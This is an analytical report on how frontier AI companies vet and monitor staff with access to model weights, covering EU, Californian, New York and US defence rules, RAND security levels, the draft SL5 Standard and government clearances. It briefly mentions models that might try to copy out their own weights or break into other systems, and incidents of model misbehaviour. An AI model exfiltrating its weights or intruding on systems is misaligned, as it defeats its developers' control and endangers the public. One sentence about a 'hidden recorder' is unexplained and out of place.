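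They first asked each company about its approach to vetting, insider-threat detection and continued monitoring of people in privileged roles. A company could answer that in vague, reassuring terms. They also asked how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed, which is harder to answer vaguely. An answer in the thousands would suggest that vetting described as "strict" is a fairly light check.

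The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access, and whether any roles are closed to them. US discrimination law limits what a company may do with such a count. The letter cites an April 2025 report which found that people with family or money in mainland China are especially exposed to pressure from the Chinese government. That finding supports asking about family and financial ties instead, because citizenship is a poor measure of that exposure. The count would miss a US citizen whose parents live in Shanghai but include a Chinese national whose close family has moved to California. The senators also relied on Linwei Ding's conviction, but the judge overturned the espionage part of it some months later.

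The senators also asked whether each company would tell the government if it suspected that a foreign-linked actor had taken weights or other sensitive information, or if one of its own models tried to copy weights out or send information to China. Another question was whether each company believes it can currently "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers. A company that answered no in public would alarm its investors and encourage attackers, but it can be more candid in a letter to a Senate office that agrees to keep the answer private.

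### The disclosures side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that neither the policy passages in METR nor the company statements described above show whether the company runs the check. The company may still run it.

| Company | Who is checked | What is checked | Do checks repeat? | Contractors | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Personnel", roles not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though it monitors for insider risk | Not stated; hosting partners need insider-threat protections | Auditors review overall security; not stated for vetting |
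| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Auditing is among its listed security practices; not stated for vetting |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Third parties may test weight security; not stated for vetting |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Secrecy and outside assurance

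Companies have some good reasons not to disclose how they vet staff. An intelligence service that knows which records an employer searches can choose a candidate whose records are clean, or spend a year cleaning them. If it also knows which roles get the deepest checks, it can tell which employees are worth bribing. Disclosure carries legal risk too. If a company publishes a detailed standard and falls short of it even once, a plaintiff can quote the standard against it, and any rule that mentions foreign ties will attract the attention of discrimination lawyers.

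These reasons justify less secrecy than the companies practise. The US government publishes its security clearance questionnaire and the guidelines officials use to judge the answers, so foreign intelligence services have had years to study both. The system still has some value, because investigators check the answers against other sources and lying on the form is a crime. A private employer can't threaten liars with prison in the same way, which is an argument for keeping some of its methods secret. But a spy would probably gain little from learning that a company repeats its checks every year or applies them to contractors, and might even be deterred from applying.

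The main argument for some outside assurance is that developers have reason to do less vetting than the public would want and to describe it in generous terms. Thorough vetting costs money, delays hiring and irritates the candidates that every laboratory is competing for. If stolen weights end up with a criminal group or a hostile state, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Anthropic's statement may be true, but a company with weak checks could have made the same one.

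An auditor could narrow the gap without publishing anything useful to a thief. The auditor would take a sample of people with privileged access, including vendors' engineers as well as the company's own staff, and check whether each person's screening was finished before their access began and whether it has been repeated since. The company could then publish the auditor's conclusion and the share of files that passed, while keeping the methods and names confidential. Auditors already work this way when they certify companies under ISO 27001, so the main change would be to agree on more thorough checks and report on them separately.

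Such an audit would have limits. The company would normally choose and pay the auditor, and complete files don't prove that the checks can identify a future thief. But audits are good at finding exceptions. Suppose a laboratory's written policy requires six weeks of checks, and a famous researcher it has just recruited from a competitor wants to start on Monday with full access. The policy wouldn't show whether the laboratory granted access early, but an auditor could tell from the dates in the researcher's file.

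## What do AI laws and codes already require?

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York expressly requires developers to screen their staff. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest, since its signatories commit to background checks on people with access to unreleased model weights. The Code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they protect their model weights, but a company could probably satisfy both laws without mentioning vetting.

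### Background checks in the EU's Code

The European Commission (2025) published the Code in July of that year. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and an appendix to that chapter deals with insiders. Signatories must run "background checks on employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters (the Code's term for weights). They must also check people who can get into the systems that manage this access. The rule addresses sabotage as well as theft, because people with write access can tamper with a model and those with read access can copy it.

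An engineer who can copy the weights clearly needs a check under this rule. So does a researcher who is likely to get permission to copy them for a two-week experiment, because the rule extends to access that a person "might reasonably obtain". The rule does not require a check for a recruiter, even one who can waive other people's checks. It is less clear whether "contractors" includes the employees of a cloud company that stores the weights.

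A researcher who only sends questions to the model through an interface is probably outside the rule too, however much they know about how the company built it. The Code requires background checks to protect the model's weights, and has no equivalent requirement for algorithmic insights. If the Code had existed when Google hired Linwei Ding, who stole information other than weights, it would have required a check on him only if his job gave him a way to access the weights.

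The Code does not define a background check, so a signatory could comply with a light check or a very deep one. It also does not specify which findings should count against a candidate, who decides, or whether the company should ever repeat the check. Its stated objective is to protect weights from insider threats "attempting to gain work-related access". This describes infiltrators, but most known insider threats became threats after they joined.

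Some of the Code's other measures apply later in a person's employment. Signatories must train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface. They must review at least every six months who has authorisation. That review would catch an engineer who kept old permissions after changing teams, but not one who still needs the access and has since accepted a bribe.

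The Code also requires "periodic personnel integrity testing" but does not explain the term. In policing, an integrity test usually means staging a temptation, such as a planted wallet, and watching what the officer does. The Code's wording might allow an AI company to comply either by having a fake headhunter offer an engineer money for internal files or by sending all staff an annual questionnaire about honesty, which would be much cheaper but much less informative.

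(The Code's insider measures cover AI models as well as people. Signatories must isolate models so that they cannot copy their own weights out, which is a problem no background check will help with.)

The checks an employer may run also depend on where the employee works. EU data protection law lets a private employer handle records of criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. A company may therefore run different checks under the Code at its offices in different European countries.

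### How far the Code binds a company

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The article does not mention staff. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code and adhere to it can show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance some other way.

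Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but it must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Act therefore requires Meta to have adequate security, but Meta has not promised that this will include background checks, and it would have to persuade the Commission that its own arrangements are good enough.

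These signatures are probably the best public evidence that the six companies run some kind of check on people with access to model weights. The companies' own policies disclose little about these checks. The Code does not require them to disclose more publicly, because the details go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Office a report describing all its security measures and how they meet its security goal, while the public gets at most a summary.

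The Code also lets signatories substitute another measure for background checks, provided it achieves the same objective and they justify the choice in their report to the Office. A company might argue, for instance, that no new hire can copy weights without approval from two long-serving colleagues. That would protect against a single infiltrator, though it relies on the colleagues being honest. It is unclear whether the Office would accept it.

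A further exemption covers any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The exemption does not affect frontier models.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI. Since January 2026, its main duties have applied to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. These companies must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the opening summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

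According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework has to describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The company therefore has to cover insiders as well as outside hackers. But it can do so by describing encryption, permissions and logs, which are ordinary cybersecurity practices, without saying how it chooses the people who hold the permissions.

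A company might bring in vetting indirectly, because the framework also has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. These could include ISO 27001, which has loosely defined background checks.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer wrote that it repeats background checks every year for everyone with access to weights, and then skipped a year, it would have broken the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is carrying out its framework. Making voluntary promises enforceable helps anyone relying on them, but it also gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to keep those promises vague or cut them. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, so the public may not see a specific promise even when a company makes one.

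California's Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties, as the United States Studies Centre notes. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. A public finding that a developer lied about its security would harm it more than the fine. The act also protects employees who report violations, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A human-resources clerk who notices that nobody has done the promised checks would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

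New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. It requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties, much as California's law does, and neither law requires them to screen anyone. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

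### Defence contracts

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework must address risks including insider threats among the workforce. It covers source code and the methods used to build a system as well as model weights, and in that respect it fits the problem better than the EU's Code.

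It does not, however, order AI companies to vet anybody. The Pentagon must first decide which measures on insiders the framework should contain, which could be background checks, monitoring, training or a mixture, and then write them into its procurement rules or contracts. Suppliers would have to carry out any required checks under their contracts, but developers that sell nothing to the military would not. The act's intelligence provisions also direct the National Security Agency to write voluntary guidance for developers on protecting advanced AI from theft.

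Companies that do classified work already have to use cleared staff for it. That obligation comes with the classified information, and it doesn't extend to the company's other engineers just because they handle valuable weights. (Export controls can also make an employer find out whether a worker is a foreign person, but that is a question about legal status, not about trustworthiness.)

### The White House accord

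On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

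In Mascellino's account, the "internal controls" monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. None of them concerns vetting employees. OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder the day after the company's president signed.

The four layers would suit personnel screening quite well, and a company is free to give its outside auditor the vetting files too. But the accord isn't legally binding, even for the measures it covers. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

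### What each text requires, and who can enforce it

| Text | Staff checks | Status, early December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Leaves them to the company, which must ensure adequate security | Binding | European Commission, including fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires background checks for access to weights, or a justified alternative | Voluntary; six major developers have signed the relevant chapter | Indirect, through the AI Act |
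| California's SB 53 | Requires disclosure of how weights are protected, not of vetting | In force | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires much the same disclosure | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Leaves them to the company unless a contract requires them | In force; binds suppliers only through procurement | Contract remedies |
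| White House accord | Leaves them to the company | Voluntary | None |

The EU has the largest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A missing background check would not automatically lead to such a fine. The fine is for breaking the Act, and a company that fell short of the Code could still argue that its overall security was adequate. Its position would be weaker if it had falsely told the AI Office that it ran the checks, because giving the Office misleading information is a separate offence under the Act. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*,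 but frontier developers replace their models so quickly that this extra time hardly matters.

Enforcement has begun, mostly through questions to companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how they had changed their security practices after recent incidents in which models misbehaved. The same powers would let the Commission ask for a list of everyone with access to a model's weights and the date the company finished checking each person.

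The Commission may not have enough staff to review the answers it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

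If a company's report to the AI Office omits a failure in its background checks, the correction will probably come from someone inside the company. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which an engineer could use to report, for example, that they received access to the model weights before anyone had even checked their identity.

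## What do security frameworks for AI recommend?

The main security frameworks for AI broadly agree that people with more access need closer checks, but they differ in how much screening they recommend. The industry baseline leaves background checks out of its advice on insiders. RAND's framework for algorithmic insights introduces them at the third of its five levels. The SL5 Standard, the most demanding of them, would have every employee fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire. All of these frameworks are voluntary and rely mostly on expert judgement.

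### The industry's baseline

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* describes how such companies approach security, drawing on their publications and on conversations with their security staff. To limit the harm insiders can do, it recommends giving people only the access their jobs require and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. It also recommends keeping permissions up to date, monitoring for unusual behaviour, labelling sensitive information and training staff to recognise insider threats.

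None of this advice concerns whom a company hires, although the brief points companies to ISO 27001, which includes loosely defined background checks. An employer could follow all of the advice on insiders without knowing anything about a new engineer beyond their CV. The Forum calls its recommendations a starting point, so its members may well do more.

### RAND's attackers and levels

In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched a security level to each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scheme in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

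| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far fewer resources but more access |
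| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND says a system at level 3 or 4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is designed to stop. It is more cautious about level 5, the highest level, where a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of the attackers at that level.

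For screening, the important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Level 3 covers an engineer who steals out of anger or for money. If a foreign intelligence service has trained or bribed the engineer, the operation has a state's resources and probably belongs in one of the top two classes. A company could therefore reach level 3 and advertise protection against insiders, but still be unprepared for those backed by a foreign state, who worry governments most.

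RAND's main recommendations in 2024 included setting up insider-threat programmes and reducing the number of people authorised to access model weights. Its experts disagreed about how large the reduction should be. A large one is at least conceivable because, as RAND observed, most work with a model does not require flexible read access to all its weights.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

From level 2 upwards, RAND's framework for securing model weights recommends keeping them on servers and off laptops, which blocks many ways of stealing them. A company can't restrict algorithmic insights in the same way, because researchers need to discuss them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most valuable insights will be the hardest to steal.

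The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them carried over from RAND's work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The study also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which testers succeeded in 91% of their attempts to pick up sensitive information by sight.

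The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. Screening offers little protection against this, because a person can pass every check, work honestly for years, leave on good terms and then reveal confidential information to a new colleague.

### How compartments work

RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret research into parts and giving people only the parts they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company where one team has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of training data.

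Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy to her laptop. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part relevant to Chen. Only custom and good judgement keep Chen from seeing the rest.

At level 3, the company formalizes the boundary by giving each compartment a codeword, keeping a list of who may see its contents, and having those people sign a separate confidentiality agreement. Someone on the list writes a summary for Chen that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because no material has passed between these two compartments before. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.

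At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The two teams work in separate secure facilities, and nobody can access more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. People who move between these compartments go through a cooling-off period.

Compartments limit the damage from a mistake in vetting. A spy on Chen's team could steal her team's work but would learn little about the recipe. An intelligence service that wanted everything would have to recruit someone in each compartment, and each additional person it approached might refuse, confess or make a mistake.

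Compartments also make research harder. Chen might have found a flaw in the recipe if she had been able to read it, and the study acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Somebody also has to know enough about every compartment to decide what the company should work on next. That person probably needs the most thorough vetting, even if they rarely work with the model weights.

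### What RAND's higher levels ask of staff

RAND's levels are cumulative, and the measures for insights are in addition to those for weights. At level 1, staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. Level 2 adds security training, whistleblower protection and a formal exit procedure. In that procedure, the company revokes a departing employee's access, recovers devices and confirms that the person has returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts.

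Level 3 adds background screening for new hires in relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers who work heavily with insights. The study mentions commercial and government screening services but does not specify which records to search or what should disqualify someone. The company also randomly checks desks and devices, and uses software to detect unusual behaviour.

At level 4, employees would need approval for international travel, and would have to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers and blog posts for review if these might relate to secret work. They could work remotely only from a few approved offices, and guards could search their bags when they leave a secure area. People with high privileges would have to take holidays, so that a stand-in could notice any misuse.

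An insider-risk team also compares building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. In Linwei Ding's case, comparing badge records with travel or login records might have revealed that a colleague was scanning Ding's badge for him.

Most of these additions monitor or restrict people the company has already hired, which makes sense if most known insiders became threats after they joined. They are also very intrusive. A company that reads its researchers' messages and asks about their relationships will learn embarrassing things about some honest people, and it may create some of the resentment it is trying to detect.

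Level 5 restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country's government, or by an equivalent process. It bans remote work on insights, restricts travel further and may require some staff to live on site. In the study's example, a company shares such insights only with cleared "U.S. persons" and not routinely with foreign nationals. This could severely reduce the available talent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens and could apply for clearance, but many presumably are not.

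### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's fifth level into a standard that companies could adopt. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the industry's current best practices fall short of that level.

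*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft that security engineers from frontier developers helped develop. The people thanked include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, but according to the draft, being thanked does not imply endorsement.

The draft sorts every position in a company into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and security-critical systems. Unlike RAND's SL grades, which describe a company's defences, a SenL grade describes one job, so a company at SL5 would still have many employees at SenL-1. The draft describes the jobs at the lowest and highest levels and leaves the exact boundaries to a companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025.

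| Tier | Who is in it | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Staff with somewhat more access | Same form, with deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
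| SenL-3 | Staff in the middle of the range | Same form, with deeper checks | More intensive | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Staff with more sensitive access, short of custodians | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Also two-person approval and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their use of restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

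The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the form that applicants for a US security clearance complete. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, but it would still have a detailed file on every employee, including its recruiters. Those files would be worth stealing, because a list of which engineers have debts or relatives abroad could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken millions of people's clearance records from its Office of Personnel Management. A developer that adopted the form would need to guard the answers almost as carefully as its model weights, and might be wise to ask for less information.

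Under the draft, a company reviews each position's tier every year and whenever the position's duties change significantly. It screens people again if they move to a higher tier or if monitoring turns up a warning sign. If it grants access before vetting is complete, it must add other safeguards in the meantime. The tiers also cover outside developers' staff, whom a company could easily leave out.

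The restrictions on custodians after they leave may be hard to enforce, because California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A former custodian could still owe the company a duty of confidentiality.

#### A problem with the top tier

The draft describes SenL-5 as a tier for custodians of weights, but its access rules may mean that more people need it. "Red Zones" contain every point of access to the protected network, including any offices where researchers use it. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and a SenL-5 holder must continuously accompany anyone below that tier, including staff at SenL-4.

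A company with 300 researchers on that network would therefore have to put most of them through the deepest vetting, so that the top tier was no longer small, or escort them, which would take many more custodians than its work on the weights required. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the screening rule, focuses on unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the smaller areas that hold the protected models. Applying the same limit to the escort rule would solve much of the problem.

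#### What a private company can't do

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". They doubt that the tiers are enough against the most capable states, and list whether private vetting is adequate as an open question. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. The draft also requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models, partly because private vetting might miss a sophisticated spy.

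The later wording separates two routes. In one, the government investigates people and decides whether they qualify, which the task force thinks would give the strongest assurance. In the other, a company applies the SenL tiers itself, although the task force says information held by the government would help greatly.

The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or who work at offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. A company can search an American's court records fairly easily, but may find nothing comparable for someone who grew up in another country, and a lack of records doesn't rule out past misconduct. The draft also doesn't settle whether employers can legally carry out the proposed monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, including California.

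### Four jobs in the tiers

The draft clearly assigns tiers to a recruiter and to an engineer who can copy the model's weights. It is less clear about a researcher who uses an unreleased model through a restricted interface and an engineer who runs the company's login system, so their placements are inferred from the duties attached to each tier.

The **recruiter** belongs in SenL-1. The company would check the disclosure form, run baseline checks and repeat them every 18 months. This screening seems stricter than a recruiter's access to models justifies, but tiers based on that access may not account for a recruiter's power to waive other people's checks. A company that lets recruiters keep this power could treat its hiring system as security-critical and raise their tier.

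The **researcher** probably belongs in SenL-3. Just Security proposes a similar middle tier for people who query unreleased models, with closer review of their regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. At SenL-3 the researcher would have to report foreign contacts and observe limits on second jobs. A rule like that would have given Google a clear reason to act when it learned of Ding's company in China, without first having to prove theft, though it would not have made Ding honest about the company.

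The login engineer probably belongs in SenL-4, because control of the login system can amount to privileged access. At that level, the company would interview the engineer and the engineer's referees, and require notice of travel and a second person's approval for critical changes. If the engineer could single-handedly grant access to weights, SenL-5 would be the safer choice.

The **weights engineer** belongs in SenL-5 and faces the most intensive monitoring, along with restrictions that continue after leaving the company. When two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The second can come from a lower tier, which saves money but leaves the company relying heavily on the custodian, who can often persuade a junior colleague that an unusual request is routine.

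If the researcher later needed the weights for a short project, the company might be tempted to grant provisional access and finish the SenL-5 vetting afterwards. The researcher could then return to their old role before anyone had checked their references.

### Evidence for the tiers

None of these frameworks reports a test of whether its tiers stop insiders. For its study of weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. For its study of insights, it consulted 20, including three with expertise in human intelligence (spying through people) and one in AI research. Both groups were reasonable to ask about security but small, and the experts were estimating what would work.

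The experts agreed most about the basic measures at levels 1 and 2, and they overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations were among the main threats to insights. They disagreed sharply about measures that would slow research down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that supporters of strict security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense of protecting them, and more research on vetting would not settle that.

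The tiers direct the most spending to checks on the people who could do the most harm, which makes sense without much evidence. Just Security points out that the US government also grades jobs by the damage their holders could do. It is much harder to show that the extra checks work, for instance that interviewing an engineer's former manager will reveal a future thief.

Paying attention to staff after they join has better support. The draft standard reproduces guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which finds "compelling evidence" that some types of insider crime often follow workplace behaviour such as continuing disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues. This supports bringing managers and human resources into an insider-risk programme. But disgruntlement isn't a good test for spies, because most unhappy employees never steal anything.

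The draft does not explain why SenL-1 staff need new checks every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. These intervals look arbitrary, and the difference between them is surprisingly small given how much more damage SenL-5 staff could do.

### What they would cost

The frameworks do not give costs for their personnel measures, but the screening intervals indicate the workload. A company with 3,000 employees, 200 of them in SenL-5, the top tier, would have to complete about 2,050 repeat screenings a year, or roughly eight every working day, even if everyone else were on the slowest schedule. Only about 185 of those would be for the top tier. The company would probably get more protection for its money by checking recruiters every five years and spending the savings on its custodians.

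Screening may harm a developer more by driving away candidates and staff than by adding to its security budget. Candidates with several offers may choose a company that doesn't ask about their foreign contacts, and current staff may leave when their employer introduces new restrictions. A shared standard would help with recruitment, because no developer would lose candidates by being the only one to ask. But companies that adopt the standard late, or never, could use their lighter checks to attract candidates.

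RAND estimates that levels 1 and 2 would impose little burden and that many developers may already have most of the measures in place. It thinks an ordinary company could reach level 3, since security-conscious defence contractors already maintain similar measures. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works, and RAND advises companies that may need them to start building their personnel programmes years in advance.

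That advice is hard to reconcile with the SL5 Task Force's aim of reaching level 5 within six months of a decision, unless a company has already done most of the vetting. A company that hasn't would have to interview hundreds of people and their referees in that time, and replace anyone who failed or refused. Engineers who already know how to run the systems that hold the weights would be the hardest to replace.

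## How do defence contractors vet people with access to secrets?

The US federal government decides which employees of defence contractors may see classified information. Contractors nominate the people who need it, and the government investigates them. The SL5 draft's tiers are modelled on this system. An AI company can copy the government's questionnaire and interviews, but it cannot ask the government to clear the people who look after a commercial model.

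### Getting as far as an application

Suppose a software engineer called Reyes has an offer from a small company that will write guidance software for a missile. The job requires access to Top Secret information, meaning information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

Before an employee can get a clearance, her employer needs one of its own, usually called a facility clearance. The rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), also known as 32 CFR part 117. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for specific work that requires classified information. The company must be organised under US law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme all need personal clearances, and all three must normally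 be US citizens. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the system, says it aims to vet a company within 14 days of receiving its paperwork in 90% of cases.

Reyes can't apply for herself either. The company has to establish that her work on the contract requires access, and it must request clearances for as few people as possible. The rules forbid it to build up "a cache of cleared employees" for contracts it might win later. It can submit her name before her first day if both sides have committed to the job in writing and she will start within 45 days of getting her clearance.

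### The questionnaire and the investigation

Reyes fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. A simpler form is gradually replacing it. The company's security officer checks that her answers are complete, but may not use them for anything else or share them within the company, even with her manager.

This restriction probably makes applicants more honest, since they can tell the government things they would hide from their boss. The SL5 draft's private version of the form would give the same answers to the employer, who also decides on promotions. A company that adopted it would have good reason to keep the answers from managers.

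The depth of the investigation depends on the level of access. The industrial security rules use one tier of investigation for Confidential and Secret information (Tier 3 in the government's five-tier system) and a deeper one for Top Secret (Tier 5). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes a move to three tiers (low, moderate and high), which all investigating agencies should be using by September 2027.

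*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the next steps. The agency runs quick checks on Reyes's identity, citizenship, credit and police records. An investigator then compares her answers with a wider set of records and, at her level, interviews her and people who know her. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

DCSA (2025) publishes what it charges federal agencies for individual checks. A search of the FBI's investigation files costs $24, and a search of the national police database costs $6. A check with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, costs $10. Interviewing somebody who knows the applicant costs $424. A frontier developer could easily afford all of these for every employee, but it has no legal right to buy the first three.

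If nothing adverse has turned up, the government can grant Reyes temporary access, normally for no more than a year, before it finishes the full investigation. Early starts are common across all government vetting, including for jobs that involve no secrets. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers can start before a final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The government therefore often accepts some risk to fill a job sooner, as an AI company might when a researcher wants to start right away.

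### How an official decides

The investigator doesn't decide whether Reyes gets her clearance. A trained government official, the adjudicator, reads the file and applies the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. There are thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
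- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

The adjudicator weighs favourable and unfavourable information together rather than adding up a score, an approach SEAD 4 calls the "whole-person concept". The factors include how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again.

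Suppose the investigator finds that Reyes owes $30,000 after a divorce, and that her brother works for a ministry in a country known for stealing American technology. The adjudicator would want to know whether she is repaying the debt, what her brother does, how often they talk, and whether her ties to the United States are strong enough that she would resist pressure applied through him. Neither fact disqualifies her automatically. Deliberately leaving her brother off the form might hurt her more than the relationship itself, because under SEAD 4, intentional falsification counts as evidence about whether a person will protect secrets.

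SEAD 4 requires officials to resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", so an adjudicator who still has doubts about Reyes denies her clearance. Officials don't need to show that she has done anything wrong, so they will turn away some people who would never have betrayed anyone. But an adjudicator who is only mildly worried can approve her with a warning, and one who sees a serious but manageable risk can recommend approval with an exception.

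The guideline on outside activities is relevant to the AI cases because an adjudicator would ask about activities like Linwei Ding's company in China and Abdulrahman Alfozan's role at a Saudi investment firm, but only if the adjudicator knew about them.

A clearance makes Reyes eligible for access but does not entitle her to read any particular document. She also has to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government and have a "need to know" the information for her work. A colleague on a different missile programme should refuse to show her its designs.

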